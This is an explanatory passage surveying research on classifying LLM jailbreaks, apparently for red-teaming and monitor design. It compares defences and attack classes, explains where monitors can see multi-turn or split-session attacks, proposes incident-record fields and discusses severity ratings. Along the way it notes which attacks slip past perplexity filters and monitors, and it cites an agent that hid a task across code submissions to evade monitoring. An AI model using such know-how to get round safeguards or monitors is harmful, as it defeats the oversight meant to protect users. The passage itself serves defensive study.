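Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes (small classifiers) to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On new prompts from attacks in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

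The probes did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful attacks and left each one out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the missing attack was typically below 70% and often below 50%, though the probes transferred better on the Mistral model. An accuracy below 50% suggests that a probe had learned a feature that predicted success in the training attacks but failure in the new one.

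The abstract describes transfer as specific to attack families, but the experiment left out one attack at a time, so similar attacks from the same family could remain in the training data. To test families, the researchers would need to compare a probe's accuracy on new attacks from a family it was trained on with its accuracy on attacks from a family it wasn't. If accuracy were no higher on the familiar family, a defender could not use the family label to predict what the probe can detect.

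*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) gives more reason to expect different types of jailbreak to have something in common. The paper calculated a direction in the activations for each type and compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. The paper also tested subtracting one type's direction while a model processed jailbreaks of other types that had succeeded before. Qwen 14B then consistently refused them, and the effect was weaker in the other models.

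The two results are compatible because jailbreaks could share a direction that makes refusal less likely while differing in the details that decide whether a given prompt succeeds. Similarly, the *SoK* on robustness found that successful prompts from each attack formed their own cluster in an early layer, while in a deep layer all the jailbreaks occupied a region separate from harmless prompts. This suggests that a monitor might recognise either a particular attack or jailbreaks in general. Neither finding shows that attacks in one class resemble each other more than they resemble attacks in other classes.

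Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared models instead of jailbreaks in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (later retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*). They applied 33 attacks to 313 requests and sampled ten replies to each prompt from 20 open models. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other.

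Angell and colleagues also tested whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, which made the two models' representations more alike. Jailbreaks developed on the imitator then worked better on the original. The experiment pooled all 33 attacks, so it did not compare technique classes. But it does show that a defender can learn something about an attack's likely success by testing it on a similar model, without classifying it.

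### Whether one defence covers a whole class

Classes would be most useful to a defender if a safeguard that stopped one attack also stopped the others in its class. Luo and Han compared 15 defences but tested them against only five attacks, chosen for their strength on undefended models. Two of these attacks, Adaptive and DSN, belonged to the class of prompts optimised on open models, and the other four classes had one attack each or none.

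DSN and Adaptive, two attacks in the same class, responded very differently to a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable. The filter cut DSN's success rate from 93% to 1% on Vicuna, an older open model, and from 94% to 2% on GPT-3.5. Adaptive stayed at 100% on both. The attacks also differ on newer models without any defence. Adaptive succeeded on 74% of requests to GPT-5.4 mini, and DSN on 2%. Someone who tested only DSN would wrongly conclude that a perplexity filter protects against the whole class.

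The *SoK* on robustness tested five defences against all 13 of its attacks. It measures each defence by the percentage reduction in an attack's success. The table shows results for two defences on Mistral 7B, for the four classes with more than one attack. Llama Guard is a filter, and CircuitBreaker retrains the target model.

| Class | Reduction with Llama Guard | Reduction with CircuitBreaker |
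|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the text (BON, Flip) | 98%, 96% | 94%, 71% |
| Prompts that another model writes (PAIR, AutoDAN-Turbo) | 25%, 31% | 47%, 83% |
| Human-designed strategies (ReNeLLM, DrAttack, CodeAttacker, PAP) | 59%, 56%, 96%, 33% | 69%, 23%, 80%, 68% |
| Model-specific flaws (MultiJail, CipherChat) | 87%, 90% | 86%, 60% |
| Share of variation between classes | 74% | 19% |

Random classes would give a share of 33%. On Llama 3 8B the shares were 71% for Llama Guard and 14% for CircuitBreaker, so the contrast holds on both models. The classes predict how well the filter works but not how well retraining works, possibly because a filter reacts to the form of a prompt, which these classes largely describe. A third defence, which inspects the model's activations, stopped nearly everything, including all of CipherChat's successes on both models. But it stopped only 20% of MultiJail's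 successes on Mistral and 49% on Llama, although the *SoK* puts CipherChat and MultiJail in the same class.

In *JailbreakRadar*, whether an attack uses existing jailbreaks predicts almost perfectly whether one defence, a small prompt-screening classifier called Prompt Guard, will stop it. Seven attacks from three different classes either are jailbreak prompts from the internet or start from existing jailbreaks, and Prompt Guard reduced the success rate of all seven to 1% or less. It left PAIR at 56%, TAP at 59% and DrAttack at 57%. Within the class of fine-tuned attackers, MASTERKEY, which starts from existing jailbreaks, fell from 56% to zero, while AdvPrompter, which doesn't, fell only from 34% to 29%.

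Chu and colleagues think the seven attacks are easy to detect because their prompts resemble each other and look unlike ordinary messages. GCG, the suffix search, is the one clear exception to the rule about starting points. It needs no existing jailbreak but still fell from 57% to 12%. Its odd-looking suffixes may have made it easy to detect, since a perplexity filter reduced it to 9%.

Since no single defence covered every attack, Luo and Han tried combining several. The most protective combination they recommend uses two input filters, a safety reminder in the prompt and three output filters. On GPT-5.4 mini, it reduced the success rate of all five test attacks to zero. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it did the same for four of them and cut SequentialBreak's rate from 99.5% to 16.5%. It also rejected about 8% of a set of harmless prompts written to sound dangerous. Without the defences, neither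 model had rejected any of these prompts.

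## Choosing a classification and recording an attack

None of these schemes reliably predicts both an attack's success and the effect of a defence, so the best choice depends on what the classification is for.

A benchmark needs classes that don't overlap because its designer has to decide how many attacks to draw from each. If ReNeLLM counts as both rewording and role-play, a tester who samples both classes may run it twice and report two averages that partly measure the same thing. MLCommons says benchmark developers also have to justify their coverage, reproduce the test and explain failures. Its rule of one class per attack helps them do this, but its taxonomy leaves out conversations. A tester who wants to include them needs another list of attacks and a rule for choosing each attack's main label.

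An incident record should stay useful after the classification scheme changes. If a coder writes only "multi-step jailbreak", a later reader can't tell whether that meant a conversation, a fabricated dialogue or help from another model. A description such as "one request containing one invented reply, answered once" would fit any later scheme. What to record also depends on who will read it. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers, treats information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate tools, and warns that conflating them can produce mechanisms too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight. For example, a team repairing a filter needs the exact input, while a regulator may only need to know what happened and how often.

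Someone who designs a monitor needs to know where an attack becomes visible, which the name of its technique may not reveal.

### What a monitor can see

An attack's observation scope is how much a monitor must see to detect it. The *SoK* on multi-turn jailbreaks distinguishes three levels. A turn-level monitor inspects the current message, the reply or their immediate context. A session-level monitor reads the whole conversation. A cross-session monitor links several sessions, or several branches of one search. The branches can start in the same session, but the monitor must be able to link them through a shared target, earlier history or feedback.

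The table applies these levels to attacks described earlier.

| Attack | One turn | One session | Linked sessions or branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, encoding or a MASTERKEY prompt | The whole attack | Nothing more | Reuse of the same prompt |
| Fabricated dialogue in one request | The whole attack, if the monitor reads the entire request | Nothing more | Reuse of the same dialogue |
| Crescendo | The harmful reply, if there is one | The gradual approach to it | Repeated runs |
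| PAIR | One version of the prompt | Nothing more | The series of revisions |
| Tempest | One message and its reply | One branch | The coordinated search |
| A request split among sessions | Usually one harmless-looking piece | Usually the same piece | The pieces and their combined purpose |

Detection depends heavily on whether the monitor reads the model's replies. The last question in a Crescendo attack may look innocent, but the answer can be plainly harmful, and an output filter can catch it without seeing the earlier turns. To recognise the attack before that answer appears, the monitor needs the whole session. If the attacker splits up the request, there may be no harmful answer to catch.

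Some attacks split among sessions may still be detectable from a single session. In Srivastav and Zhang's version, the same model divides the harmful request, answers the pieces and combines the results. The first call presumably contains the original request and the last one produces the finished answer, so a monitor could detect the attack from either call alone.

The *SoK* assigns a scope to each dimension of an attack, so one attack can have two scopes. It lists Crescendo as session-level under dialogue escalation but turn-level under strategy refinement, and Tempest as turn-level under strategy refinement but cross-session under branching. A designer who looked up only one entry could build a monitor whose scope is too narrow. The scopes for branching and session splitting come from analysing how the attacks work, since the *SoK* includes no experiments on either.

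### Detecting split-up requests

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on harmful tasks that a user splits up within one conversation with an AI agent. They started from DecomposedHarm, a 2025 dataset by Chen and colleagues that divides each task into three to thirteen innocuous-looking requests (median seven). The dataset contained only user messages, so Pramod and colleagues had Gemma 4 26B, an open model, write the agent's side and simulate its tools, which produced 582 harmful and 583 harmless transcripts. Their whole benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, including prompt injections and refusals.

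The comparison covered 17 monitor configurations, which differed in how much of the transcript the monitor read, how often it gave a suspicion score, and whether it judged the content of the conversation or the agent's actions. Monitors that judged actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on split-up requests. AUC is the chance that a random harmful transcript gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On prompt injections, monitors that judged actions reached 0.99, while those that judged content reached only 0.52.

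Those figures give credit for a flag anywhere in the transcript, even after the damage. Pramod and colleagues therefore defined a harm window that opens at $E$, when the agent first commits to something harmful, and closes at $O_{\text{exec}}$, when it carries out the overall goal. If $t^*$ is the position of the monitor's first flag, the aim is to maximise

$$P(E \leq t^* \leq O_{\text{exec}} \mid \text{harmful})$$

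while flagging no more than 10% of harmless transcripts. In their main example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the user before anything had gone wrong, and a flag at message 71 would be too late.

By this measure, every monitor did poorly on split-up requests. A narrow window probably doesn't explain this, because the median window was ten messages long, compared with two for prompt injections. The monitors could often detect that a conversation was harmful but not when to stop it. A designer can therefore use an attack's session scope to decide what the monitor should read, but not to predict whether it can act in time.

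The results may not carry over fully to real use. One model wrote all the agent's replies, and Pramod and colleagues expect benchmark results to overestimate safety because real attackers can invent new methods. The limit on false alarms is also high for a public service. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that flags 10% of harmless conversations would raise 99,990 false alarms in a million conversations. Even if it also caught all 100 harmful conversations, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

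Pramod and colleagues cite a finding that monitors often do better when given less text. They also cite a finding by Hills and colleagues about an agent that spread a hidden task over several code submissions. Showing monitors more history wasn't enough to catch the agent, and only a monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught it.

### What linking costs

Neither the session-level experiments nor the analysis of linked sessions establishes whether a provider could afford to monitor this way. Some monitors reread the whole transcript after every message. For 68 messages of equal length, such a monitor processes $68 \times 69/2 = 2{,}346$ messages' worth of text, almost 35 times as much as one that reads each message once. Saving earlier computations can reduce the work.

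The work of comparing sessions grows even faster. A thousand sessions make 499,500 possible pairs, and a million make about 500 billion. Providers can avoid most of this work by comparing only sessions from the same account, but they can't normally link these to sessions on another company's model.

Linking also reduces users' privacy. The provider has to store conversations and connect them to a person, an account or a payment method, which creates a history of each user's questions. Most of those users will never have attempted a jailbreak. The provider could keep short summaries or suspicion scores instead, but these may omit the harmless-looking details that reveal a split-up request. According to the *SoK*, detection has to preserve the partial goals, the intermediate outputs and the way the attacker combines them. This requirement conflicts with keeping as little data as possible.

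A provider might reasonably link sessions only for a few severe harms, or only after something suspicious happens. The second policy reduces stored data but would miss an attack whose pieces all look ordinary.

### A record with separate fields

The schemes compared so far suggest eight facts to record about an attack. This list combines elements of those schemes, and no standards body has adopted it. It should accompany the usual incident details, such as the date, the target's version and filters, the harm requested, and the result.

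The first two fields are the number of real turns and the number of sessions, with a note if the attacker combined answers from several sessions. The next two are fabricated dialogue and online adaptation. The fifth is any helper and its role, and the sixth is a list of every technique in the prompt, so nobody has to decide which is dominant. The seventh is the attacker's access to the target, which might be an ordinary chat page, an interface that accepts an invented history, or the model's weights. The last is the budget, meaning the number of queries and, if known, the cost.

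Money can be a useful measure of the budget because it covers both queries and helper models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four models into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. An attack can cost less as models get cheaper, so the record should include the date of the cost figure.

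The table shows completed records for three attacks. The entry for Li and colleagues' privacy attack assumes one sampled answer, and the Crescendo entry uses the earlier run, which had four accepted questions and two refusals.

| Field | Privacy attack on ChatGPT | MASTERKEY's finished prompt | Automated Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real turns | 1 | 1 | 6, of which 4 stay in the history |
| Sessions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
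| Fabricated dialogue | Yes, one acknowledgement | No | No, but the program deletes refused exchanges |
| Online adaptation | No | No | Yes |
| Helper and role | None | A trained model rewrites the prompt offline | GPT-4 reads replies and writes the next question |
| Techniques in the prompt | Persona, invitation to guess | Rewording, plus any techniques in the original prompt | Gradual escalation, references to earlier replies |
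| Access to the target | Programming interface with a writable history | Text prompts and replies | Text prompts and replies, with control of the history |
| Budget | 1 query | 1 query, after thousands during training | 6 queries |
| **Label from the record** | **One-step** | **One-step** | **Multi-step** |

The first two fields determine the label. An attack is multi-step if the target gives at least two real replies in one session while the attacker pursues the same goal, or if the attacker combines answers from several sessions. Otherwise it is one-step. For the privacy attack and MASTERKEY, this label differs from the one Cui and colleagues gave.

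This label describes a particular run, so the record should also name the method. Automated Crescendo, for example, sometimes succeeds with its first question.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't support either label. Suppose someone posts a transcript online with three questions and three replies. If readers can't tell whether the target wrote the first two replies, the transcript could show a real conversation or a single request with fabricated dialogue. The provider might be able to tell which from its logs, but an outsider should write "unknown" in the first and third fields and leave the label blank. "Unknown" and "none" need to be separate entries, especially for helpers, because a provider's logs may not reveal them.

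### Common errors

Coders often misclassify an attack by relying on its paper's title or abstract, which would mislabel the privacy attack as multi-step. A record with a family label but no count of real replies is a warning sign of this mistake. The coder should find the experimental procedure and count the replies the target actually gave.

Coders can also mistakenly count preparation as part of the conversation. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) avoid this error in their study of jailbreak prompts for cyberattacks. Their attacker can refine a prompt offline with other models and harmfulness classifiers, but they call the attack single-turn because the target model receives one finished prompt. If a record lists twelve steps but the target's logs contain one reply, the coder has probably counted preparation.

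The same study shows how easily a reader can confuse harm with technique. Hossain and colleagues combined 125 plain harmful requests with 912 rewriting strategies to make 114,000 prompts. Six language models voted to assign each plain request to one of 14 categories, such as phishing or malware, and its rewritten versions kept that category. The label "phishing" therefore describes what the attacker wants, and the prompts under it use all 912 strategies. A list that presents phishing and role-play as alternatives mixes harm with technique. Hossain and colleagues criticise an earlier study for this confusion.

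Readers may also assume that a risk doesn't exist because a taxonomy has no class for it. A test suite could cover all seventeen classes in the MLCommons taxonomy without testing any multi-turn conversations. This error often appears as a coverage chart with every box filled and no list of exclusions. Testers can guard against it by recording attacks that fit no class and reporting how many there are.

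### Rating severity

Neither the technique nor the number of turns shows how much harm a jailbreak could enable. This mattered in practice in a dispute over Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and the US government imposed export controls on it three days later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass the model's safeguards. The researchers had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

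Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the demonstration. Anthropic judged the jailbreak minor and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's argument depends on what other models could already do, not on the number of turns.

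Anthropic then proposed rating jailbreaks on four criteria and began developing the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported that a more detailed draft was published on 3 July. The draft covers only cyber jailbreaks.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output speeds up even experts |
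| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | The attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt or within two tries |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero regardless of the other criteria. Reviewers can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

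An attack's length affects its severity rating only through the third criterion, and only if a longer attack takes more human effort. A one-step prompt that an expert spends a week perfecting could be harder to use than a ten-turn attack that a program runs automatically. The helper and budget fields are therefore more useful for rating severity than the one-step or multi-step label.

Anthropic also shows that a jailbreak's severity can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. In its example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common piece of logging software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been severe then. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain and the severity level are both zero. A severity rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools that the rater compared,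 even though the attack's class can be permanent.

Other scoring systems measure different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, uses the formula

$$\text{Score}=10\,(0.25V+0.15M+0.30R+0.30F).$$

Here $V$ is the share of vendors affected, $M$ the share of models, $R$ the share of subjects on which the technique works, and $F$ the average fidelity of the output. A technique scores 6.95 if it affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has 80% fidelity. The formula has no term for capability gain, so a cyber jailbreak that worked everywhere with perfect fidelity would score 10 even if it only revealed what existing tools already provide. Anthropic would rate that jailbreak zero.

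Older systems for rating software flaws may not work well for jailbreaks. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied several of them, including the widely used Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), to 56 attacks on language models. The scores varied little between types of attack. They conclude that the criteria don't suit such attacks, though the types could also have been similarly severe. The scores combine ratings from three language models, so they also depend on how well those models applied the criteria.

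It also matters who assigns the rating. Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the Fable 5 jailbreak minor, although its comparison names the other models, so outsiders can check it. By Anthropic's account, US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but that judgment did not cover the severity of this jailbreak. Gleave and co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and set timetables for fixes on their own.

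A shared scale might narrow these disputes. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed one modelled on CVSS in November 2026. But two raters using the same scale can still disagree about which existing tools to compare with the jailbroken model, so an incident record should name the rater and the tools used for comparison beside the score.
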